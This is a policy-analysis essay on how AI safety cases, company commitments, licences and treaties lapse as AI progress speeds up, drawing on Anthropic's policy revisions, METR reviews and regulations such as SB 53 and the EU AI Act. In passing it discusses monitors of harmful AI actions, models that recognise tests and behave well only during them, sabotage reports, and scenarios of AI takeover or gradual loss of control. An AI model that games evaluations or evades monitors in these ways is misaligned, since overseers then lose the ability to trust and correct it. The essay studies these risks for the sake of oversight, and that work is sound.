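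A competitor's new model doesn't make Opus 4 any better at sabotage, so it doesn't affect a purely technical argument. It does matter if a company defends its own risks by comparing them with everyone else's. In 2023 Anthropic rejected the idea that other companies' dangerous models would make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. Under the policy in effect since July 2026, Anthropic may consider competitors' models when it decides whether to go ahead, but it must explain the comparison in its risk report. That comparison goes out of date if a competitor improves its safeguards, because Anthropic's share of the risk then grows.

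Time can also strengthen a safety case. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low, but it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Weeks without a known incident are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because Anthropic took about seven months to notice one incident from January 2026.

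### Dates, multiples, events and scopes

A safety case or commitment can expire on a date, after a set rise in compute or performance, at an event such as the start of training, or when a model falls outside a stated scope. A change that ends its validity under one rule may not do so under another.

| What changes | Date | Rise in compute | Start of training or internal use | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
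| Stronger model | At the next date | If more compute caused it | Yes | Yes |
| Better tools for the same model | At the next date | No | No | If the scope mentions tools |
| New use | At the next date | No | Only the first internal use | If the scope mentions uses |
| New attack | At the next date | No | No | If the scope mentions attacks |
| Rivals' progress | At the next date | No | No | If the scope mentions rivals |

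Reviews on fixed dates eventually catch every change, even one nobody had noticed, but usually late. If reviews happen every six months, the average delay between a change at a random time and the next review is three months.

The other rules can respond sooner, but somebody has to measure the compute, report the event or compare the model with the scope.

### Intervals in months and multiples

Early company frameworks combined two of these rules. In 2023 Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even during training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

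Naver, a South Korean internet company, is one of the twelve companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues assessed. It aims to evaluate its most advanced systems every three months, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold. A percentage score above 17% can't rise sixfold, so a rule like this needs another scale, such as training compute or the time horizon.

In each of these rules, the three-month part will usually come due first. A fourfold rise within three months corresponds to growth of

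4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256-fold a year,

and a sixfold rise to 1,296-fold. Epoch AI's best guess for software progress, combined with recent growth in training compute, gives about 50-fold a year. The multiple is still useful as protection against a single large jump.

Anthropic also left a safety buffer. It aimed to design tests that would give a warning when a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the danger level. Suppose a model only just avoids triggering the warning. By the next test it may have four times the effective compute, which leaves a factor of

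6 ÷ 4 = 1.5.

At 50-fold growth a year, the model would cover that distance in about 38 days, and at twice that pace, in 19. So the compute multiple limits how far a model can advance between tests, but it doesn't guarantee people enough time to respond. Anthropic expected that more dangerous models might need tests after every doubling, which would leave a factor of three, or about 100 days at 50-fold growth.

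In October 2024 Anthropic changed the interval between full assessments to six months or more than a fourfold rise in effective compute. It measured improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods in calendar time because it had no better measure of their effect. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due. Someone replied that the policy already required a full assessment at least every six months. The objection would hold if the duty to assess began only when somebody checked, because with a check every two months, a full assessment might come almost eight months after the last.

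Google DeepMind dropped its two numbers in 2025 and said it would test its most powerful models regularly, perhaps more often if progress sped up. Anthropic's current schedule for risk reports doesn't include a compute multiple either. The company publishes a report every three to six months, and each describes the situation as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Just before a new report comes out, the information in the last one may be seven months old. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, those seven months contain about as much progress as 13 months did at the old pace.

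Anthropic shortens this gap for the most important changes. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. The 30 days start when Anthropic itself makes that determination, so a slow decision postpones the deadline.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers more of the causes. A company that signs it agrees to update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the safety argument no longer holds. The reasons can include further training, new tools, more inference compute, a change in use or a serious incident. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must update the report before releasing the changed model. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least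 every six months, with some exceptions, which should catch changes that nobody noticed at the time.

### Assessments when training or internal use begins

Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment each time a company starts to train or internally deploy a new frontier model, Stanton reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). Because companies often use a model internally before releasing it, this would cover a period when only the company can observe the model. The number of assessments would also rise with the pace of development. A company that built a new generation every 180 days would make about four a year, and one that did so every 30 days would make about 24.

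The two assessments would have to use different evidence. When training starts, there is no finished model to test, so the company can only forecast what the model will be able to do. By the time internal use begins, the company can test the model, so it should use the second assessment to check whether the forecast was right.

The rule also needs to define a new model. Otherwise, a company could release a long series of small updates without ever starting a "new" model. Companies fine-tune models constantly, and even a small amount of fine-tuning can change how a model behaves. In its 2025 report, Anthropic exempted only updates that used less than 5% of the original fine-tuning compute and that it didn't expect to affect the model's alignment.

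Risk can also change while a company isn't training or deploying anything new. If it runs the same model for a year, outsiders may develop much better scaffolding and attacks without triggering another assessment. Amodei's proposal would require companies to disclose serious incidents, but by then the harm may already have happened.

### Which later models the 2025 report covered

Anthropic had run a lighter version of the alignment audit on Claude Opus 4.1 before releasing it. It then checked the model against its list of conditions, found that none had failed, and concluded that the report covered the new model. METR agreed, but partly because of information that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, including details of how the two models differed. The public could read the conditions but couldn't fully check whether Opus 4.1 met them.

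The report covered evidence up to August 20, 2025, and Anthropic finalised it 67 days later, on October 26. It did not cover Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, although both came out before that date. Anthropic excluded Sonnet 4.5 because it had additional capabilities and was more likely to recognise that it was being tested. For Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gave only the second reason. A rule based only on capability might therefore have treated the old safety case as valid for Haiku 4.5, even though the tests behind it had become less reliable.

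A scope lets one careful analysis serve several models, which matters because the analysis takes so long. The summary of *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), a talk by Sam Bowman of Anthropic, describes a six-month project that gathered information from hundreds of people. If three months of early-2025 progress now takes 48 days, a team that still needed six months would finish its case long after a new model had moved outside the scope. The team would have to work faster, reuse earlier analysis or define a wider scope.

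Anthropic has since tried a wider scope. In its Opus 4.6 report, quoted in the full review by METR (2026), it claims that any model trained under its current standard practices "in the near future" is relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals. This could cover several generations, but "near future" has no end date and outsiders can't see when the practices change. Anthropic also promised a sabotage report for every future frontier model that exceeds Opus 4.5's capabilities. It explained in the Opus 4.6 report that this would avoid difficult and subjective judgements about whether a model had crossed a danger threshold.

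### Safety cases that update continuously

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes using software to keep a safety case up to date, with methods from the self-driving car industry. Each claim has one or more measurable indicators. If an indicator passes its limit, the software marks the claim and every conclusion that depends on it as doubtful. People then revise the argument or restrict the system. Cârlan and colleagues apply the method to a safety case about AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

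Suppose a safety case assumes that a monitor catches at least 95% of harmful actions. The company could test the monitor every night with simulated attacks. If a new attack cut the rate to 80%, the company would find out the next morning instead of at a review six months later. How long the safety case stayed valid would then depend on the test results, and nobody would have to forecast the pace of AI progress.

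Continuous updating works best for assumptions that a computer can check. Nightly tests can measure a monitor's success rate, but they can't show whether the safety case omits a way the model could cause harm. A model that recognises the tests could also behave well during them, keeping every indicator within its limits. Somebody still needs the authority to stop using the model when an indicator goes outside its limits. A continuously updated case therefore still needs a date for people to reconsider the whole argument.

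Anthropic already revises some safety cases quickly by hand. METR reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report dated 20 days apart, February 11 and March 3, 2026.

### What a two-year promise covers

Commitments go out of date too, but the effects depend on what was promised. The table compares a term of two calendar years with a term of two years' worth of progress at the past rate.

| Pace after the promise | Past-rate progress in two calendar years | Calendar time for two years of past-rate progress |
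|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2 years | 2 years |
| Doubles after one year | 3 years | 1.5 years |
| Doubles at once | 4 years | 1 year |
| Falls to a quarter | 0.5 years | 8 years |

Suppose a company promises not to train models above a certain size for two years, and its rivals then start progressing twice as fast. Over those two years, the company would give up as much progress as it had expected to give up in four. The promise would become harder to keep, and the company might try to get out of it. But the people the promise protects would still get the two years they had counted on.

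With a permission, by contrast, the public bears the extra risk when progress speeds up. If a regulator approves a model for two years based on today's tools and attacks, and progress then doubles in speed, the approval has to last through as much change as four years would have brought at the old rate. A limit of two calendar years or two years' worth of progress at the old rate, whichever came first, would end the approval after one year.

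When a promise of restraint is set to last until a certain amount of progress has been made, companies can end it sooner by cheating. Suppose several companies agree to advance at a quarter of the past rate until they have made two years of past-rate progress. If they all comply, the agreement lasts eight years. If they all cheat and advance at double the past rate, it ends after one year. A fixed term of eight calendar years would end on the same date whether or not they cheated.

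### Promises that companies can revise

Most company promises have no end date, but they may not last long. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause development of more capable models, or delay their release, whenever it couldn't follow its own safety procedures. In February 2026, 29 months later, it separated the steps it would take regardless of competitors from recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it couldn't follow alone. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. The original promise ended because of rivals' progress, and neither a date nor a compute multiple would have predicted when.

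People dispute whether Anthropic was entitled to do this. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic recalled that Anthropic employees had presented the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. But in the 2023 policy, Anthropic also said it would update the policy and included a procedure for doing so. Readers could reasonably have expected changes to the tests and safety levels, though perhaps not to the central promise.

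The first version of Anthropic's policy lasted almost 13 months. Between February and July 2026, four successive versions each lasted 27 to 43 days. Some of these revisions strengthened oversight, so the number of revisions is a poor measure of how much a policy has weakened. In April, according to its log of changes, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports.

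Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. They also found many phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard to tell whether a company has broken a commitment. Some companies are more open that some of their goals aren't binding. Anthropic, for example, describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "no hard commitments", according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

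California's SB 53 gives these policies some legal force, with fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. But developers may revise their frameworks, so the law holds a company to the current text, not its original promise. A minimum term would make a promise more reliable. For example, a company could commit not to weaken a safeguard for 12 months, even if it changed the rest of its policy.

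### Licences and treaties

Long fixed terms are common in other dangerous industries. The initial licence for a US nuclear power plant lasts up to 40 years. Congress chose this limit for economic and antitrust reasons, not because reactors become unsafe after 40 years. Operators can make minor changes on their own, but they need approval for changes that go too far beyond the original safety analysis. An AI licence could also combine a fixed term with limits on unapproved changes, but with a much shorter term. A company could then plan its investments without assuming that one assessment would cover every later version of its model.

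Treaties last even longer. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, took effect in 2011 for ten years, and the two countries later extended it by five years, the only extension it allowed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, but they still hold a review conference about every five years. Both treaties set requirements that stay meaningful for a long time, such as New START's limit on the number of warheads.

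A treaty that limited AI training to 10^26 operations would become outdated faster, because better algorithms steadily weaken any fixed compute limit. The countries could keep a fixed term for the treaty and adjust the limit every few months.

With a fixed term, rival governments also don't have to agree on how fast AI is advancing. METR needed 11 weeks to estimate this at one company that had given it access, and rival governments would share far less. A known end date forces them to renegotiate and lets each prepare in case the talks fail.

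Notice periods need the same attention. Under both nuclear treaties, a country can withdraw with three months' notice. If an AI agreement set the same period and AI progress then doubled in speed, the other countries would still have three months to respond, but the withdrawing country could make six months of progress at the old rate in that time.

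## How much warning there is before a gradual loss of control

People could also lose control of AI over months or years, without any single incident that a monitor could stop. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* quotes Anthropic's worry that misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intend, could keep "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them." In November 2026, Anthropic also warned investors that as Claude speeds up the company's work, it may lose sight of some processes until no person or group can easily understand and control them (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

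### From warning time to usable warning

People can't use all of the warning time between a sign of danger and the point of no return. Someone has to notice the sign, enough people have to agree on what it means, and they then need time to carry out a response. So

usable warning = *W* − (*n* + *g* + *a*),

where *W* is the warning time, *n* is the time to notice, *g* the time to agree and *a* the time to act. If the result is negative, the response comes too late.

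*W* depends largely on how fast AI advances. The other three terms depend largely on people, so they stay about the same when AI speeds up.

Suppose the sign appears when AI, at its past rate of progress, would take three more years to reach the point of no return. That gives 36 months of warning if the rate stays the same and 18 months if it doubles.

Now suppose the pace starts at double and also keeps doubling every year. After *t* years it is 2 × 2^*t* times the past rate. Adding up the progress from the start to time *T* (the integral of that expression) gives

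2 × (2^*T* − 1) ÷ ln 2.

The warning time ends when this total reaches 3, which means that

2^*T* = 1 + (3 × ln 2) ÷ 2 = 2.04,

so *T* is 1.03 years, or about 12 months. As a check, the pace rises from 2 to 4 during the first year and averages about 2.9, so that year uses up nearly the whole margin.

The table assumes a response that takes 15 months: three to notice, six to agree and six to act.

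| Pace after the sign appears | Warning time | Usable warning |
|---|---|---|
| Past rate | 36 months | 21 months |
| Double | 18 months | 3 months |
| Double, and doubling every year | 12 months | None, because the response is 3 months late |

Doubling the pace halves the warning time but removes six sevenths of the usable warning, because the 15 months allowed for a response stay the same. Even 15 months would be quick for a legislature, since New York's RAISE Act will have taken longer than that to come into force after it first passed.

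A better test might reveal the danger earlier. Doubling the margin to six years of progress at the past rate would add 18 months of warning if the pace held steady at twice that rate, but only about seven months if it kept doubling every year. Responding a month faster adds a month of usable warning in either case, so preparing a response in advance becomes more valuable relative to better tests as AI accelerates.

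Slowing AI development would directly lengthen the warning time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that gaining time this way "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible.

The margin is the weakest part of the sum, because nobody knows how much progress separates any particular sign from the point of no return. It also may not shrink smoothly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its misalignment analysis that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

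### From "less than a factor of 2" to a threshold met

Between August and November 2026, Anthropic changed its public position on whether AI had doubled its rate of progress, the core of its threshold for accelerated research. Zinner compared the successive documents.

| Date | What Anthropic stated |
|---|---|
| August 14 | Leading indicators point to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" |
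| October 26 | It may not identify a significant acceleration until after it has happened |
| November 2 | It has already missed such an acceleration in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | It doesn't consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, but is uncertain |
| November 10 | It has met the threshold, based on future models and its overall rate of progress |

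The last two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns where Anthropic expects its research to go.

The August report described the situation on July 15. METR, which had calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private version, thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by then, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. If it had, 118 days passed before the company announced that it had met the threshold. At 1.9 times the past rate, 118 days of progress equals more than seven months of progress at the past rate, or a fifth of a three-year margin.

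METR had objected that Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators, which can show a change before finished models do.

Outsiders were poorly placed to notice a gradual loss of control for themselves. Chan and Huamani observe in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that most details about AI and its risks have come from AI companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves.

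The announcement was easy to miss. It appeared in an amended share prospectus, and Zinner found no separate notice in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

By then the company had barely started on the last term in the formula. It told investors that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Its policy includes plans for this stage, though, such as recording critical AI development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems.

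### Acting on an expectation

A threshold that counts as met when a company expects to cross it has one clear advantage over a threshold based on test scores, which lag behind research. A new model's scores reflect work that researchers finished months earlier, and analysts then need scores from several models to establish a trend.

The averaging alone can use up a lot of warning time. Suppose the pace of progress doubles every year, and a company measures it as an average over the previous 12 months. That average reaches twice the past rate nearly six months after the pace itself does. By then the true pace is 2.8 times the past rate. An accurate forecast would remove this delay and could trigger precautions before the doubling.

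But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. Anthropic didn't tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from describing forecasts for future models. Outsiders therefore can't test the company's reasoning or later compare its prediction with what happened.

An expectation can also be wrong. If a company stops work because it expects a doubling that never comes, it loses that work for no benefit, and people may take its next warning less seriously. Regulators worry more about the opposite error, because a company that wants to avoid new duties can lower its expectation more easily than it can change a measurement. Anthropic's decision in November went the other way, but so far the threshold has committed it to little that is burdensome.

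In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz predicts that Anthropic would change or find a way round a threshold if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless. He also expects the company to treat a clearly dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically hadn't. That makes the thresholds depend heavily on the company's good judgement.

A regulator could reduce both risks by having companies file dated forecasts in confidence. An expected doubling could trigger simple preparations, such as booking outside testers and rehearsing a shutdown. More burdensome duties could wait until the doubling had been measured, or until it was forecast by a company whose earlier forecasts had proved accurate.

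### The spring jump and the unreleased model

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, was a possible sign that progress was accelerating. It came two months after Claude Opus 4.6 and scored well above the earlier trend on Anthropic's capability index. If the trend changed with Opus 4.6, the index went from rising 15.7 points a year to rising 67.4, which is 4.3 times as fast. Anthropic would then have made progress in two months that would have taken more than eight at the earlier rate.

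Other readings of the same scores made the change look much smaller. The gap between the two models was about eight points, or six months of progress at the old rate. If the trend changed one model earlier, with Opus 4.5, the acceleration was only 1.9-fold. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, so the jump wasn't clear evidence that AI had started to speed up its own development.

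The 1.9-fold reading turned out to be close to METR's November estimate. But waiting for that estimate meant a seven-month delay. If METR is right, Anthropic made as much progress in that time as it would have made in about 13 months at the past rate. Someone who acted on the most alarming reading in April, however, would have overestimated the lasting change by a factor of more than two.

Even specialists underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial one, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

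People outside the company also see its models late, if at all. In August, Anthropic revealed that it had a model, Model 2, that is more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and that it plans to use only internally (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). In Mowshowitz's account of the risk report, Model 2 was just 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the capability index, or about a month of progress. But the difference was largest on the ability that matters most for automated research. On a test of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

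If the public sees each model three months after employees start using it, the time to notice is at least three months for anyone who relies on public releases. At 1.9 times the past rate of progress, that delay covers what would once have taken nearly six months. For a model like Model 2, the delay lasts until the company chooses to disclose the model. Brinsa reports that METR dated models from the day most Anthropic employees could use them, which is a better starting point for a warning than the release date.

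### Whether more evidence would bring agreement

A sign of danger does little good if people still disagree about what to do after seeing it. METR's 2025 pilot forecasting study with the Forecasting Research Institute gives some idea of how far evidence can change people's minds. The participants were 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and 10 "superforecasters", who have very good records in general forecasting competitions.

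METR asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much within some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median answer was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians moved to 20.5% and 18%, so this result would remove most of the two groups' disagreement about acceleration. Tests with day-long tasks would have changed their forecasts much less, partly because many participants already expected AI to do well on them by 2027.

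The experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but a wide gap remained.

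So a good test might quickly settle whether AI research has sped up but still leave people arguing about whether the speedup is dangerous. The numbers are only suggestive, because there were 18 participants and their answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude.

The threefold acceleration now looks more likely than it did to most participants. The last two-year period that could count runs from the start of 2027 to the end of 2028. A steady double pace would produce four years of progress at the past rate, short of the six required. A pace that started at double and kept doubling every year would produce 8.7 years. This comparison is rough because METR measured the doubling at one company, Anthropic, and against a later baseline.

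METR's November findings quickly changed some forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) now think that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. In August, the group's earliest forecast was Daniel Kokotajlo's, which gave such AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Patel (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026) had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade, and now expects it by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027.

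According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover could happen within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. If a takeover happened in that window, the 15-month response in the earlier example would come three to nine months too late. These forecasters know each other's work and were partly reacting to the same METR report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

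These forecasts are all about what AI will be able to do. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

### When people lose influence a little at a time

People might also lose control without a rapid advance in AI or a system that tries to seize power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want.

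Each step toward a gradual loss of control can look sensible. A company that keeps human managers may lose business to one with faster and cheaper AI managers. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies depends less on taxing wages, much as some oil-rich states depend little on taxing their people. Weaker governments and dependent citizens are then less able to restrain the companies. Kulveit and colleagues think these changes could reinforce one another until people can no longer reverse them.

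Measured capability may be a poor clock for a gradual loss of control. If every company stopped training better models, measured capability would stop rising, but businesses and ministries could keep handing work to the models they already had. A highly capable model also displaces no workers while it stays in a laboratory. AI's share of paid work or income would track the transfer of influence more closely. It would also be a better clock than total output, which might keep growing at 3% a year while AI's share of it rose from a tenth to a half.

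Suppose that a share of 10% is the first clear sign of danger and that people can't reverse the change once AI does half of all work. At 10%, AI does one ninth as much work as people. If that ratio doubles every year, it reaches one after

ln 9 ÷ ln 2 = 3.2 years.

If the ratio doubles every six months, the warning time is about 19 months. Both percentages are guesses, but statisticians could measure how fast the ratio grows.

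The ratio has grown much faster at Anthropic. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its products, up from low single digits before February 2025. If the share went from 3% to 80% in 15 months, the ratio of AI-written to human-written code doubled about every two months. The ratio for a whole economy would probably grow far more slowly, because many jobs are harder to hand over than coding. People can also keep control of a project without writing its code, as long as they decide what to build and can understand the result.

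Measuring shares of work or income can therefore miss the decisions that matter most. If a president always follows an AI adviser's recommendations, the adviser still adds almost nothing to AI's share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues suggest supplementing familiar statistics, such as workers' share of income, with measures such as how many major company decisions AI makes. Those decisions are harder to count, because a manager who signs whatever the software proposes still appears in the records as the decision-maker.

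There may be a long warning before a gradual loss of control, but people could waste most of it. There may be no incident that makes them take notice, and many will be benefiting from cheaper services or higher profits when others ask them to stop. A three-year warning would be too short if it took five years to agree to stop.

### A century of change in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) ask readers to imagine that all the scientific and technological developments of the century after 1925 had arrived within ten years, while people thought and made decisions no faster than before. About six and a half years passed between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic bomb test, but governments in this scenario would have had about eight months.

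The problems would also overlap. Suppose a legislature normally faces one major new technology every ten years and takes three years to agree on rules for it. If ten arrive in one decade, they require 30 years of work. Unless the legislature can handle several at once, it falls further behind each year, so agreement takes longer while the warning time shrinks.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could cause this kind of acceleration, because AI research effort can grow far faster than the number of human researchers. Better AI could also help officials understand proposals and negotiate, but some decisions may have to be made before that help is available. They therefore want governments to start preparing early. In the formula, this means governments would do some of the agreeing and acting before the sign appears.

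Sceptics doubt that technology as a whole can move so fast. Several superforecasters in METR's study cited technical and physical barriers and human intervention as reasons not to expect extreme events. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that the spread of AI will depend on how quickly people and organisations can change, and that such change took decades with electricity. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, is sceptical of recursive self-improvement itself.

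Even a few slow steps can keep calendar time relevant. Suppose nine months of the three-year margin are spent building factories and power stations, which AI can't speed up. If everything else goes ten times faster, the other 27 months shrink to 2.7, and the warning time is still almost a year. If construction also went ten times faster, the warning time would be less than four months.

How reassuring this is depends on where control is lost. If dangerous AI has to spread through the economy or build new industries first, slow construction and cautious customers give people more time. But they give little protection if an AI company loses control of its own research, since that requires no new customers and perhaps no new factories. In that case, experiments and training runs are more likely to be the slow steps. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence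 Explosion?*, discuss computing power and training time as possible limits on how fast AI could improve itself.

The social bottlenecks that slow AI adoption also slow the response. An agency that takes three years to adopt an AI system may take just as long to agree on how to restrict one.

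## When one policy runs on several clocks

Drafters can have good reasons to state one part of a policy in days and another in compute. The parts may be consistent at the pace of progress the drafters expected but contradict one another at a faster pace.

### A treaty with three clocks

Suppose several countries sign a treaty with these rules:

- A company must wait 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it in research on later models.
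- On the day training ends, the company files a safety case for that research. The case stays valid until the company's effective compute has risen fourfold.
- The countries meet to review the treaty once world output has doubled.

The drafters assume that effective compute grows smoothly, at tenfold a year. A fourfold rise then takes

ln 4 ÷ ln 10 = 0.60 years,

or 220 days. The company can start using the model on day 90 and has another 130 days before it needs a new safety case.

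If the pace doubles, effective compute grows 10 × 10 = 100-fold a year. At four times the pace it grows 10,000-fold.

| Pace of progress | Wait ends | Safety case lapses | Treaty review, at 3% economic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | Day 90 | Day 220 | After 23 years |
| Double | Day 90 | Day 110 | After 23 years |
| Four times | Day 90 | Day 55 | After 23 years |

At four times the pace, the safety case lapses 35 days before the company may use the model. The review that could fix this is 23 years away, and by then about 156 consecutive safety cases would have lapsed.

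The order in which the two periods end reverses once progress is about 2.4 times (220 ÷ 90) as fast as the drafters assumed. METR's 95% interval for the speed-up at Anthropic, 1.5 to 2.8, includes that figure. The comparison is rough because METR measured scores on a capability index, not effective compute. But a regulator with evidence of that quality couldn't tell which period would end first.

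### Steps that change order

The drafters wanted a valid safety case in place when the company started using the model. If the case lapses on day 55, the company has to either start on day 90 without one or write another.

Writing another safety case may not help. Anthropic finished its 2025 sabotage report 67 days after the last evidence in it. If a safety case takes that long to write but is valid for only 55 days from the date of its evidence, it expires before it is finished. A rule meant to delay internal use by 90 days would then ban it altogether, which some people would welcome but the drafters never decided to do.

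The EU's AI Act also combines compute and days, but it mostly avoids this fault. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, as it stood in July 2026, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the compute threshold for systemic risk, or after "it becomes known that it will be met".

The second condition usually sets the deadline, because companies plan their compute in advance, as ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 112 Notification of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* points out. The Commission's draft guidelines told providers to estimate the compute before pretraining and to notify if the estimate was above the threshold, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models* (2025). If a company settles its plans a month before the run, the notice is due about two weeks before training begins, however many chips it has.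 If only the crossing counted, the notice might arrive when the training run was almost over. The company with 10,000 chips in the earlier example reaches 10^25 operations after 29 days, but a company with 100,000 such chips gets there in under three days, and two weeks later it has used nearly six times the threshold.

### Gaps that no rule covers

California's SB 53 uses compute and revenue to decide who has to comply, and sets its deadlines in days. A developer counts as large only if its revenue exceeded $500 million "in the preceding calendar year", in the text that AGORA reproduces. Suppose a company trains a model above the compute threshold and earns $400 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027. It doesn't become a large developer until January 1, 2028. Throughout 2027 it must report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't have to publish a safety framework or send California summaries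 of the risks from internal use. Its effective compute could grow tenfold in that year at the pace the treaty's drafters assumed.

EU rules have a similar gap for companies that modify someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these companies take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The reasoning training that produced o1 probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, so another company could make an improvement of that size without becoming a provider. The Commission set the threshold high to spare the many companies that make small changes.

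A provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it is above the threshold. According to the FAQ, if the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. Without that rule, a provider could have postponed the duties by prolonging the dispute, because Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

Future models might create a gap in the treaty's waiting period too. Goemans and colleagues discuss continual learning, in which a model's parameters keep changing while people use it. A waiting period that begins when training ends would never begin for a model that is always training.

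### Choosing the slower clock

When a policy offers more than one way to count time, each party has a reason to prefer the one that suits it. The treaty's tenfold figure, for example, assumes that software efficiency only doubles each year, which is the bottom of Epoch AI's range. The safety case lasts 220 days under that assumption and 129 days under Epoch AI's best guess. A company could defend the longer period and a regulator the shorter one, even if they agreed on the facts of every training run.

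They could also disagree about which operations count. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because it is impractical to keep measuring later training. California's SB 53 also counts later training. A model with 9 × 10^25 operations of pretraining and 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning is above its threshold, but would be below it if only pretraining counted.

Companies may also be able to choose whether a model is new. The EU's draft guidelines applied a compute test to a provider's own fine-tuning. In the final version, further development by the original provider never creates a new model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary. The provider's duties still run from the start of pretraining through every later phase, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* notes. But if the treaty borrowed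 the EU's definition of a new model, a company could keep improving one model for years without starting another 90-day wait.

If a supplier lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk AI system before the EU's rules for such systems apply, it can keep selling the same design without meeting them, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The rules apply to systems that screen job applicants from December 2, 2027, so suppliers of those systems have a reason to make a first sale before then. A significant change to the design ends the exemption, which also gives suppliers a reason to delay improvements, including those that would make the system safer.

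### Rules that move their own clock

A rule can change the speed of the clock it runs on, and this may be harmless. If the 90-day wait slows the growth of effective compute by a fifth, the safety case lasts 220 ÷ 0.8 = 275 days instead of 220. The drafters' forecast is wrong, but the safety case lasts longer because effective compute is growing more slowly than they expected.

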